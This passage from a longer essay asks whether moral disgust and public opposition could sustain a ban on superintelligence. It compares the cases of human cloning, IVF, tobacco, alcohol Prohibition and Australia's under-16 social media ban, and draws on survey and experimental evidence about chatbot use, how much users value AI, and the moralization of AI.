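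Most of those patients, however, have had better options. A couple who both carry the gene for a hereditary disease can use donated sperm or eggs, or have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Cloning would offer something new mainly to people who cannot produce sperm or eggs and insist on a genetic link to their child.

A few people were eager to clone humans. Soon after the news about Dolly, an American physicist said he wanted to open a cloning clinic. In April 2002 an Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, reportedly claimed that a patient was eight weeks pregnant with a clone. By early 2003 a group called Clonaid was claiming three cloned babies. Nobody has verified these claims. They suggest that demand was small but not zero, since Antinori and Clonaid said they had found willing parents.

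It is hard to know how much larger demand would have been without the moral disapproval. In 1997 human cloning was dangerous, widely despised and soon to be illegal in many countries, and any of these could have deterred would-be parents. Caplan's explanation is still plausible, because cloning's main drawback, that it cannot bring back the dead, does not depend on moral disapproval. But his prediction has not been properly tested, because nobody has ever offered safe and lawful cloning for sale.

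### The quarrel over embryos and the comparison with gene editing

Arthur Caplan had another explanation for the laws themselves. He argued that cloning had become one of the most widely outlawed activities in the world because of abortion politics. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life had a strong reason to oppose cloning for research, whatever they thought of cloned babies.

Their involvement brought organised support to the broad bans, which passed the House twice and became law in several states. But it split the large majority that opposed cloned babies, so the United States never passed a national ban and the UN adopted a declaration that many countries refused to support. Legislators could probably have banned reproductive cloning nationally in 1997 or soon after if they had been willing to separate the two questions.

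Macintosh (2024), in *Human Reproductive Cloning, Heritable Genome Editing*, looks for the causes of the cloning bans by comparing cloning with heritable genome editing, a newer technique that changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or early embryos in a way that the resulting child can pass on. Like cloning, genome editing alarms many people and might harm the child. Yet American legislators have not rushed to prohibit it as they did with cloning.

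Macintosh points to two differences between cloning and editing. First, cloning is asexual, and people wrongly associated it with copying a person, whereas an edited child still has two genetic parents and nobody would mistake it for a duplicate. Second, cloning became tied to the fight over destroying embryos for their stem cells. By the time editing arrived, scientists had learned to make and edit similar cells without creating embryos, so there was no comparable fight. Macintosh predicts fierce opposition to future techniques that destroy many embryos, such as in vitro gametogenesis, a still futuristic process in which a couple would create hundreds of embryos and discard nearly all of them.

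Macintosh acknowledges a complication in the comparison. Since 2015 Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's budget that forbids the agency from considering applications for clinical trials involving heritable genetic modification. Because the FDA cannot approve such trials, legislators have had little need to ban them. Macintosh predicts that if Congress relaxed the clause to allow the correction of mutations that cause serious disease, it would not pass a ban in its place. She expects politicians to be less tolerant of attempts to enhance healthy children.

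Other governments have prohibited editing more directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies. *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as 'irresponsible'* (Wei, 2024) reports that a new Chinese ethics guideline forbids all clinical research on germline genome editing. So editing was restricted in China, and in practice in the United States, even without an embryo dispute.

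The FDA interprets the budget clause as also covering mitochondrial transfer, which can help women avoid passing on certain inherited diseases, so the clause blocks a treatment that some families want. Hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it. Evidently, an obscure rule renewed in each new budget can keep a technology off the market without a national campaign of disgust. However, this rule is easy to keep in place partly because few families would benefit from the treatment.

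### Why people clone dogs and horses

Owners can now pay a company to clone a dog, cat or horse. The technique is essentially the one that produced Dolly, so animal cloning gives some idea of what happens when demand is stronger than it is for human cloning.

In 2003 Arthur Caplan noted that people kept trying to clone dogs because there was a lot of money in it, but were failing because dogs have a complicated reproductive system. A firm called Genetic Savings and Clone was already advertising online to bereaved pet owners, and Caplan accused such companies of not being entirely honest about what they could deliver. South Korean scientists produced the first cloned dog in 2005. Caplan argued that clones cannot replace the dead, and he predicted that demand would disappear once people understood this. His argument applies to pets as much as to people, since a cloned dog would not know the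 old one's tricks. Some owners buy clones anyway, which should lower confidence in his prediction.

Revulsion at animal cloning is weaker than at human cloning but still common. In 2026 Gallup found that 27% of Americans thought it acceptable to clone animals, three times the figure for humans, while 64% thought it wrong. The proportion who accept it has never exceeded 40%. When Gallup asked specifically about cloning dogs, cats and other pets, 82% were opposed and 15% in favour. This opposition did not prevent a trade in cloned pets, because the trade needs only a few rich customers and no law forbids it.

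This supports the sceptic's emphasis on demand, but demand isn't the only difference between cloning horses and cloning people. A horse breeder can accept a long series of failed pregnancies and sickly foals. A fertility clinic that did the same with women and babies would face lawsuits, prosecutions and the loss of its doctors' licences, even if the public felt no special disgust at cloning. Disapproval also has to become law or professional discipline before it can block a determined buyer. People disapprove of adultery and pet cloning, for example, without expecting the police to stop either.

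### What happened with IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) met both moral alarm and strong demand. Doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to a womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978.

Several objections to cloning were first made against IVF. In the title of a 1971 article, Kass asked whether babies conceived by IVF were "Unethical Experiments on the Unborn". About 25 years later, his first specific objection to cloning was that it would be an unethical experiment on the child. Critics had also complained that IVF was unnatural and that it wasted scarce medical resources on making more children. Pimple observed in 1998 that such complaints applied equally to cloning but no longer had much force, because society had accepted IVF.

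Daar says that the public reacted negatively to IVF at first but became steadily more positive as it proved safe and effective. Infertile couples badly wanted children, and the healthy babies they had through IVF were better evidence than bioethicists' reassurances. By the late 1990s the United States had more than 200 clinics for assisted reproduction. Gallup says Americans now widely regard IVF as morally acceptable, although they are divided over the destruction of leftover frozen embryos, a usual consequence of treatment, which 49% consider acceptable and 43% consider wrong.

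That division counts against a simple version of Macintosh's explanation. IVF has led to the destruction of a great many embryos, yet most people accept it. Concern for embryos seems much more effective against a technique few voters expect to need than against one that has helped their friends have children.

IVF also had the advantage of surprise. Daar points out that the early trials attracted little attention and that the public first heard of IVF through reports of success in humans. People learned that human cloning might be possible when the only evidence was a sheep, and they had time to imagine armies of identical soldiers. Governments then banned it before the public could see a healthy cloned baby. Bryan Caplan may be right that people would soon get used to clones, but the bans may have preserved the disgust by preventing the experience most likely to weaken it.

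If IVF is a fair guide, repugnance usually gives way when many people want something badly and it turns out well. IVF is only one case, and its acceptance has not spread to cloning, which Americans reject almost as firmly as they did in 2001. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that revulsion can stop a technology that many people want. The history of cloning does not show that it can, because cloning has never had many would-be customers.

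The history of IVF suggests that disgust may not eventually turn the public against chatbots, which people were already using before a norm against them could form. A ban on superintelligence would come at an earlier stage, as the bans on cloning did, while people could still only imagine the benefits and dangers.

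## Have popular products been restricted anyway?

IVF overcame its critics partly because so many people wanted it. But governments have restricted cigarettes, alcohol and children's social media accounts even though these also had enormous numbers of users, with widely varying results. The sceptic therefore needs to show more than that many people use AI.

### Cigarettes

The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42.4% in 1965 to 26.5% in 1992 and 9.9% in 2024, according to *Federal cigarette smoking rate dips below 10%* (2026), a notice from UW-CTRI, a tobacco research centre at the University of Wisconsin. Fortune (2026) gives a preliminary figure of 9% for 2025, from a government survey of more than 24,200 adults.

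The medical evidence against smoking came first. In January 1964, when about 70 million Americans smoked regularly, a committee advising the US surgeon general reported that male smokers died of lung cancer at about eleven times the rate of other men. Congress required a health warning on every packet from 1966 and banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from 1971. These measures treated smoking mainly as a danger to smokers and left them free to ignore the warning.

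A few states limited smoking in some public places in the 1970s, when there was still little evidence that smoking did lasting harm to bystanders. In 1981 a large Japanese study found more lung cancer among non-smoking women whose husbands smoked, and in 1986 the surgeon general concluded that second-hand smoke causes the disease. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988, and California banned it in most indoor workplaces from 1995. Scientific American's *Speakeasy Smoking?* argues that once people knew smoking harmed others, they felt obliged to reproach smokers, and that government policy encouraged them to speak up.

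The psychologist Paul Rozin called this kind of change moralization, in which people come to treat a preference or a practical worry as a matter of right and wrong. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, gave smoking as the clearest current American example. They argued that second-hand smoke made smoking an offence against other people, which allowed governments and employers to prohibit it. They also suspected that people had come to find ash and cigarette butts more disgusting. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022), in *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, cite Rozin and Singh (1999) for the claim that people came to consider smoking immoral as they came to see it as damaging to health.

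The data in the 1997 article, however, come from questionnaires completed by 103 people who avoid meat. The researchers found them through notices on a university campus and in a natural-food shop. They compared 36 people whose first reasons for avoiding meat were moral or ecological with 26 whose first reasons concerned their health. The moral group scored 9.9 on a combined measure of disgust at meat, against 6.9 for the health group, and rejected a wider range of animal foods. Yet the two groups rated the taste, smell, texture and appearance of meat similarly.

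A single survey cannot show whether the moral objection or the disgust came first. The article also cites an earlier study of vegetarians, by Amato and Partridge, in which only 12% said dislike of meat was one reason they gave it up, although many later found the smell nauseating. This suggests that disgust more often results from giving up meat than causes it. Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, in which a researcher describes a later series of studies, identifies perceived harm as a powerful cause of moralization.

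Cigarettes seem to have followed the same order. They were glamorous in the 1950s, but by the 1990s many Americans thought smoking was disgusting and wrong. So even if few people find AI disgusting now, more could if they were convinced that it harmed others.

Other parts of the history of smoking are less encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a popular product. Almost half of the fall in smoking had happened by 1992, before most bars and restaurants went smoke-free, so the strictest rules affected a shrinking group. Many smokers also wanted to quit. Fortune attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, public education, smoking bans and changing manners, and the effect of moral disapproval is hard to separate from the rest. About 7% of American adults now use e-cigarettes, which supply nicotine without the smoke. Any American aged 21 or over can still buy cigarettes, six decades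 after the surgeon general's report.

### Alcohol

American opponents of alcohol won a national ban, which opponents of tobacco never have. The Eighteenth Amendment to the Constitution, in force from January 1920 to December 1933, outlawed the manufacture, transport and sale of intoxicating drinks, but not their consumption.

Prohibition followed a century of campaigning. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (Blocker, 2006) describes a public culture that was deeply hostile to alcohol by the time the ban began. Films and popular fiction portrayed drinkers as flawed people, and many newspapers refused liquor advertisements. The Anti-Saloon League, which led the campaign, cared so much more about the law than about personal virtue that it did not ask its members to stop drinking.

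Many people who voted for state and local bans wanted to close the saloons where other people drank, but went on drinking at home themselves. Americans also drank nearly a third more alcohol per person in 1913 than in 1900, even as the campaign advanced. Blocker thinks the increase helped the prohibitionists, because it created a real public health problem. The number of people who use a product is therefore a poor guide to whether voters will ban it.

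These voters got a stricter law than they expected. Congress settled the details only after the states had ratified the amendment, and the Volstead Act counted any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol as intoxicating. Brewers had assumed that moderate-strength beer would stay legal. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later.

Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so economists have had to infer consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased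 it. But *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10–20%.

Figures for the years after repeal are firmer because they come from tax records. Blocker puts consumption just after repeal at 1.2 US gallons of pure alcohol per person a year, less than half the level before Prohibition, and says it did not pass the old peak until the early 1970s. Miron and Zwiebel think it returned to roughly its old level within a decade of repeal. The Depression had also left people with less money for drink, so Prohibition does not account for all of the difference. Prohibition probably reduced drinking for some years, but a large illegal market survived.

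The usual explanation for repeal is that the ban caused crime and contempt for the law. *From Prohibition to Regulation*, by the sociologists Harry Levine and Craig Reinarman, describes massive, open violation of the ban, with alcohol readily available in most of the country. Blocker thinks this cannot be the main reason, because voters had heard these complaints by 1928 and still elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, over Al Smith, who opposed it. In his view, the Depression changed their minds, because a legal liquor trade promised jobs and tax revenue.

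The 1928 election is weaker evidence than Blocker suggests. Hoover's party was campaigning during an economic boom, and Smith, a Catholic, faced religious prejudice. Still, repeal needed the same large majorities as the original amendment, and its supporters won them only after the economy had collapsed. Even in the late 1930s, two fifths of Americans surveyed still favoured national prohibition, though that was too few to bring it back.

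*What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* rejects the conclusion that prohibition always fails. It argues that later partial prohibitions have substantially improved health, with little enforcement and acceptable social drawbacks.

### Social media accounts for under-16s

Australia's ban on social media accounts is partial because it applies only to children under 16. When it took effect on 10 December 2025, no other country had imposed such a ban nationwide. Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online* lists ten services, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, that must take "reasonable steps" to keep children under that age from holding accounts. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to A$54.6 million, but children and their parents face none.

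In November 2024, while parliament was considering the bill, a YouGov poll found that 77% of Australians supported the ban, up from 61% that August. The adults polled would not lose their own accounts, because the ban applied only to children too young to vote.

*Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that platforms had removed or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts by mid-January. But many children kept an account or opened a new one. When eSafety, the Australian internet regulator, surveyed parents whose children had used social media before the ban, nearly 70% said their children still had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok.

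A later eSafety study of children aged 10 to 15 found little change. According to *Αυστραλία*, a Greek news report from enikos.gr, almost 86% had used at least one restricted platform before the ban, and more than 81% still did three months after it began. Daily use fell only from about 60% to 58%. About half of those who kept their accounts said the platform had never checked their age. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a study that found 85% of children aged 12 to 15 still using social media six months into the ban.

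Some children also turned to services outside the ban. The eSafety study recorded more use of messaging apps and online games. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which is not one of the ten restricted services. Holt also reports that children's use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly.

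The government has answered that no age limit works perfectly. In The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, the assistant minister Andrew Leigh compares the ban to the minimum drinking age and says it has changed the conversation among parents. The article also reports that parents had become less aware of what their children did online. The government plans to double the maximum penalty for companies.

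Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, prefers a comparison with seat belts, which Australia made compulsory in the 1970s despite claims that it could not be done. But a seat belt protects a passenger even if nobody else wears one, whereas a child who quits social media alone loses touch with friends who stay. Researchers have studied this kind of trap in experiments. A ban could free children from it by making them all leave together, but it cannot do so while four in five remain.

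Other governments began to follow before they had any results. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for age limits in November 2025, and in spring 2026 Britain consulted on whether to set one. In April 2026 Jahangir and Scott described other countries as racing towards similar bans.

### Comparing the three restrictions

| | Cigarettes | Alcohol | Social media for under-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the harm | Smokers and people near them | Drinkers, their families and the public | Mainly the children using it |
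| Visibility of the harm | Obvious smoke, but slow and hidden disease | Obvious drunkenness, but slower liver disease | Mostly private, and hard to trace to one cause |
| Substitutes | Nicotine gum, later e-cigarettes | Weak beer, home-made wine, smuggled spirits | Messaging apps, games, platforms outside the ban |
| Target of the rules | Places of use, advertising, price and sales to the young | Manufacture and sale to almost everyone | Accounts held by one age group |

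Large numbers of users did not prevent any of these restrictions. In each case, many supporters expected to lose little because they were non-smokers, drank at home or were over 16. They could also point to someone who needed protection from other people's choices or from a powerful industry. Rozin and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to moralize an activity if it harms children, which may help explain why the Australian ban won such broad support while scientists still disagreed about how much harm social media does.

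Popularity mattered more after the rules took effect. The rules on smoking tightened over decades as smoking became less common, but they always left smokers a legal supply. Prohibition removed almost the whole legal supply of alcohol at once, and smugglers and home producers replaced part of it. In Australia, many platforms let children stay, so the children did not need a black market. These three cases are too few and too different to isolate one cause, but they suggest that a popular product is easier to restrict than to abolish.

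A ban on superintelligence would aim to stop a technology from being developed, whereas all three restrictions limited the consumption of products that companies were already selling. Prohibition came closest to such a ban because it closed nearly an entire industry, which Blocker says the federal government has very rarely done. But people already knew how to make alcohol and could do it in a kitchen. If building superintelligence required enormous data centres, regulators would have far fewer producers to watch. A ban would also have to restrain companies and governments that expected great wealth or power from the technology, and their behaviour is hard to predict from that of smokers, drinkers and teenagers.

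## How much do people want AI products?

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, roughly five times the share who smoke. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults that February for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They found that 49% used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 24% used one every day. In 2024, 33% said they had ever used a chatbot. Pew has since changed its wording, but the older question should have included at least as many people, so the rise is probably real.

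### The scale of use

In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This is the company's own count, and someone who asks one question a week presumably counts as much as someone who uses ChatGPT all day.

Independent figures from outside the United States are patchier. IT-Online's *Gen Z knows AI better than other generations* (2026) reports that 47% of Generation Z (people now in their teens and twenties) use AI daily or almost daily, more than any other age group. Kaspersky, a security software company, surveyed 7,200 people in various countries to get this figure, so it is only a rough guide.

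British surveys differ on how many students use AI. Stephenson and Armstrong, in *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, call AI use among undergraduates "near universal". But Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities in which almost a third said they did not use AI in their studies at all.

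Some of the variation comes from how surveys define use. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) cites a survey in which 85% of American students had used generative AI for coursework in the past year. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that 57% used it for coursework at least weekly and about one in five did so daily. Growth may be slowing among young people. Higher Ed Dive's *Gallup* reports that 51% of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI every week in early 2026, only four points more than a year earlier.

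### What people get from chatbots

People mostly use chatbots for practical purposes. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for work. A quarter of adults used them for fun and a fifth for medical advice. Only 10% used them for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

Pew also asked whether chatbots helped. Of all adults, 30% said chatbots made them more productive and 5% said less productive. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so around three in five users think they get more done. Almost as many feel better informed. But only 8% of adults said chatbots made them happier, and slightly more thought chatbots hurt their relationships (7%) than helped them (6%).

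These answers suggest that most people value chatbots as a tool. They do not show how much people would mind losing chatbots, because a useful tool may have a substitute that is nearly as good. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe could go back to a search engine or a cookbook.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure in dollars what users would lose without generative AI. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven offers, from $1 to $500. The economists then fitted a curve to the share who accepted at each price.

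Half of users would go without every chatbot for a month for about $11. The mean was $124.50, because a minority would want far more, and 12% turned down even $500. To calculate the mean, the economists assumed that nobody would want more than $500, so the true figure could be higher.

Multiplying the mean by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, the estimated gain to American consumers from these tools beyond anything they pay. The half of users below the median account for at most about 5% of this total, since none of them wants more than $11 a month. Regular users valued chatbots far more than people who rarely used them, and people who used them at work valued them somewhat more than those who did not.

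Attachment to chatbots has grown quickly. A smaller survey by the same team in December 2024 put the median at 52 cents. The paper gives two figures for July 2025, $2.27 and $3.39, both far below the latest one. The growth may not continue at that pace. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the estimates, puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. Nguyen attributes the increase since March to more users, as the value each user placed on the tools had fallen slightly.

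These sums are hypothetical because nobody received money or gave up a chatbot, and people can misjudge what they would do. A month is also short, and people might want much more than twelve times as much to give up chatbots for a year. Still, a few users value chatbots highly while many others find them only a small convenience, and the resulting gap between the mean and the median is too large for modest errors to remove.

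### Use that people did not quite choose

Some people use AI without having looked for it. Pew found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. More people read these summaries than use chatbots, but many of them probably only wanted a search engine, so their reading is little evidence of whether they would object if the summaries disappeared.

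Use at work is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.3% of American workers used language models in December 2025, up from 30.1% a year before. Such figures include both employees who chose a chatbot because it saved them time and any whose employers told them to use one. An employee in the second group might be glad to stop using it.

Other workers clearly want AI. Realtid's *Generation Z ser ner på AI-användning*, a Swedish article about an American survey of nearly 2,500 people, reports that one in six young adults had used AI at work after being told not to. Some may have done so because they feared that colleagues would otherwise outperform them.

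Universities often buy AI products for their students and staff. California State University, for example, had a $17 million contract with OpenAI to give its students and staff a version of ChatGPT. Higher Ed Dive reports that more than 3,400 people signed a petition by faculty members against renewing the contract. The faculty members argued that this version was largely the same as the free one and harmed teaching. Students who use ChatGPT under such a contract count as users whether or not anyone on campus would have paid for it themselves.

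Students also feel competitive pressure to use AI. In a survey published by Wonkhe (2026), a British higher education website, 62% of students who did not qualify for means-tested funding agreed that not using AI put them at a competitive disadvantage, or would do so, compared with 45% of those who did qualify. Students who do not qualify generally come from better-off families. The New Republic's *OK, Zoomer* reports similar pressure among the dozens of young Americans its journalists interviewed, most of whom used AI selectively and often because they felt they had to.

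Some of this pressure to keep up may come from students overestimating how many of their classmates use AI. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes a survey in which 60% of students said they used AI tools but 90% thought that the average student on their campus did. The researchers suspect, however, that some students were ashamed to admit using AI.

### The collective trap

Economists usually assume that if people choose a product, they are better off because it exists. This assumption can fail when one person's use makes life worse for non-users, as with children who stay on social media only because their friends do. A product is a collective trap when people use it because others do, though many of them would prefer that nobody had it.

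Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such traps in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram or knew people who did. The experiment had three steps:

1. Students named the payment they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual.
2. They named the payment they would need if the experimenters had also asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate, in return for money.
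3. They said whether they would want to be paid, or would give up money, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together, themselves included.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. In the first step, for example, the experimenters would later pick an amount at random and offer it to only some of the students who had said they would accept that much, and to no one else. A student who exaggerated the amount she needed might therefore miss an offer she would have been happy to take.

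| Average for current users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would want $55 | Would want $47 |
| Quitting when others have an offer to quit too | Would want $39 | Would want $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The TikTok figures imply that the average user was $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had TikTok, but would have been $79 worse off as the only person without it. The $55 is the difference between those two losses, and it measures how much worse it is to be left out. Most studies of free online services report the kind of figure in the first row, which looks like strong demand until it is compared with the last row. A researcher who saw only the $55 would conclude that TikTok was making students happier.

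To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or were tired of seeing people stare at their phones, the economists repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which people don't use to keep up with friends. Students wanted these apps to exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the research, reports that only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. When the economists asked students who wished a social media platform would disappear why they still used it, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

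The size of the trap is less certain. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. But when the economists asked users directly whether they would prefer to live in a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The third step also relied on a mass deactivation that might never happen, because the economists promised to carry it out only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, which suggests that doubt about the deactivation did not create the result.

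Unlike TikTok, a chatbot can give a person useful answers even if nobody else uses one. The trap seems most likely where people compete, as they do for grades and jobs. If half a class uses AI to write better essays, the other half may fall behind even though their writing is no worse than before.

### Parents and students who would prefer a ban

Some of the same economists tested this idea with parents. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to an advanced AI model, worth $60, for their child. Some parents would really receive the subscription. Each parent gave a price for four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than 60% higher when 80% of teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

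The experimenters also told a random half of the parents about a study of high school students who had used AI without restrictions for a semester. When these students later took a test without AI, their quantitative reasoning scores were nearly 20% lower. Parents who were told this went from expecting AI to improve such skills to expecting it to damage them, but they were willing to pay almost exactly as much for the subscription as the other parents.

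Hearing about the risk did change parents' opinion about a general rule. Among parents who had heard only about the benefits, 44% would have preferred a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 57% of those who had also heard about the risk. The likely explanation is that parents who believe AI harms children's reasoning can still fear that their own child will fall behind without it. In follow-up experiments, parents did not think better of AI when more teenagers used it, which counts against the simpler explanation that they took its popularity as a sign of quality.

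The information made more parents want a ban without reducing what they would pay, which is evidence against treating sales as a measure of political support. The experiment has limits, since the parents were valuing a product for someone else and gave up nothing by answering the question about a world without AI in education. The experiment also concerned only students, and a parent who wants AI out of schools may still want it at work.

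Fizz's *Gen Z Wants to Quit AI, But Can't* (2026), a press release from a social media company for college students, reports a larger but much weaker survey of students, 55.7% of whom said they would permanently ban AI tomorrow. Among students who used AI several times a day, 46.7% felt significant pressure to use it because they feared falling behind in the job market, and 67.6% said their schoolwork would become much harder without it.

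The figures do not support the headline's suggestion that most students are trapped. Only one in five of the heaviest users, the students who depended on AI most, would ban it, so support for a ban must have been much stronger among students who used AI less or not at all. These students may have good reasons for wanting a ban, and 35.4% of everyone in favour cited environmental damage and data centres, but a student who avoids AI is not caught in the trap that Bursztyn describes.

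The sample also has problems. Fizz surveyed students in its own campus communities and does not mention weighting the answers to match the student population. It received 9,727 answers to the first question but only 5,282 to the last, and students with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to continue. The survey is reasonable evidence that many students would like AI to go away, but the exact size of the majority is unreliable.

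### Who would defend AI products?

If a government threatened to take chatbots away, the strongest resistance among users would probably come from the minority who rely on them. If 12% of American users really would refuse $500 to go without chatbots for a month, that is about 14 million people. Many of them presumably use chatbots for work, so they would have a reason to complain and some practice at explaining why the tools matter. Occasional users would have less reason to write to a politician about something they value at a few dollars. People who use AI only to keep up might accept a rule that applied to everyone, but would have good reason to resent one that their competitors could evade.

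If AI were banned, businesses that have reorganised work around it would face the cost of changing it back. The companies that sell AI also have an interest in opposing a ban, but their current income from consumers is small compared with what users say they gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025, excluding sales to businesses, and infer that consumers keep most of the benefit. AI companies could therefore ask a large group of customers who are getting a bargain to help them oppose a ban.

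An industry's opposition does not always prevent a ban. American brewers had paying customers and a lot of property to lose in 1919, but Prohibition closed them anyway. AI investors have a somewhat different interest, because they are paying in large part for the profit they expect from systems that nobody has built yet. They would have reason to fight a ban on superintelligence even if it left every existing chatbot alone, whereas most users would lose nothing they now have.

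## Does AI provoke moral disgust or stigma?

Barnett doubted in 2023 that many people felt disgust at GPT-4. Later research mostly supports his view, but some Americans object on principle to particular uses of AI, such as AI art, AI romantic partners and weapons that fire without human approval. People who use AI can also lose the respect of colleagues or readers who find out. Researchers have hardly studied whether people think it is immoral to build a more capable AI, which is the act that a ban on superintelligence would forbid.

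### Absolute opposition to GM food

The main evidence on AI comes from questions that psychologists had already used to study genetically modified (GM) food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, asked Americans whether they opposed GM food and whether it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. People who say yes to the second question are, by their own account, consequence-insensitive. In the sample, 64% opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents, or about 45% of everyone surveyed, wanted it prohibited regardless. These absolute opponents reported more disgust than other respondents did at the thought of someone eating GM food.

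In a later study, *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, the same team (Inbar, Scott and Rozin) surveyed 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany. Most opponents in each country opposed such food regardless of the consequences, including 93.1% in France and 87.4% in Germany.

Other psychologists doubted that disgust was the emotion involved. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) also found that people who scored as easily disgusted on a widely used measure were more likely to favour absolute restrictions on GM food. But when they measured the emotions more finely, a tendency to feel creeped out by strange and slightly deviant events, which is a form of fear, predicted absolute opposition. A tendency to be put off one's food by such events did not predict it in the same way. If this is right, even the best-known case of "disgust" at a modern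 technology may be unease about something unfamiliar.

The question itself is also flawed. Someone who thinks GM food causes cancer may find it hard to imagine that it is safe, and may say "no matter how great the benefits" just to register strong opposition. GM maize and soya were also already the norm on American farms when the psychologists asked the question, so a product can stay on sale even when nearly half of a population says it is absolutely opposed to it.

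### Who opposes AI on principle?

Inbar is also one of the six psychologists who wrote *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper led by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her supervisor Michael Inzlicht. What appears to be the latest version reports four studies.

The first study measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines moralized AI about as much as GM food and vaccines. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), which reposts a summary of the research, gives a total of 69,890 headlines and ranks AI above both other technologies. The moralization of AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

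AI ranked above vaccines even though the period included the Covid-19 pandemic. But journalists write headlines to attract attention. Many people who read a headline with a moral tone, such as one that accuses an AI company of stealing from novelists, may go on using the company's chatbot.

The researchers therefore also surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of people opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents objected to it regardless of its consequences (consequence insensitivity). Most also thought that a little of it was as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity), and that it would be wrong even in a society that accepted it (universalism).

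This is a majority of opponents, who were themselves a minority of the public for every use, so it does not show that most Americans oppose AI on principle. If just over half of the opponents of the least popular use were consequence-insensitive, they made up about 22% of the public. Their share cannot have exceeded 44% for that use, or 6% for the most widely accepted use. By comparison, 86% of Americans call human cloning morally wrong.

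An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which had only two studies, stated more plainly that most participants did not oppose using AI, and that most of those who did would not change their view even if AI proved beneficial. A still earlier version reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four uses (art, companionship and legal work), a qualification that later summaries leave out. The fourth use was apparently chatbots, so opponents were most willing to weigh the consequences of the product that people use most.

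### One attitude or several?

The researchers next asked whether people judge each use of AI separately. They used structural equation models to test how many underlying attitudes were needed to explain people's answers to many questions. A model with a single attitude fitted best, so someone who moralizes AI art probably also moralizes AI lawyers, even though the two have different risks and benefits.

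People can have a general attitude to AI, so that those who object to one use tend to object to others, and still object to some uses much more than others. Opposition ranges from 6% to 44% depending on the use.

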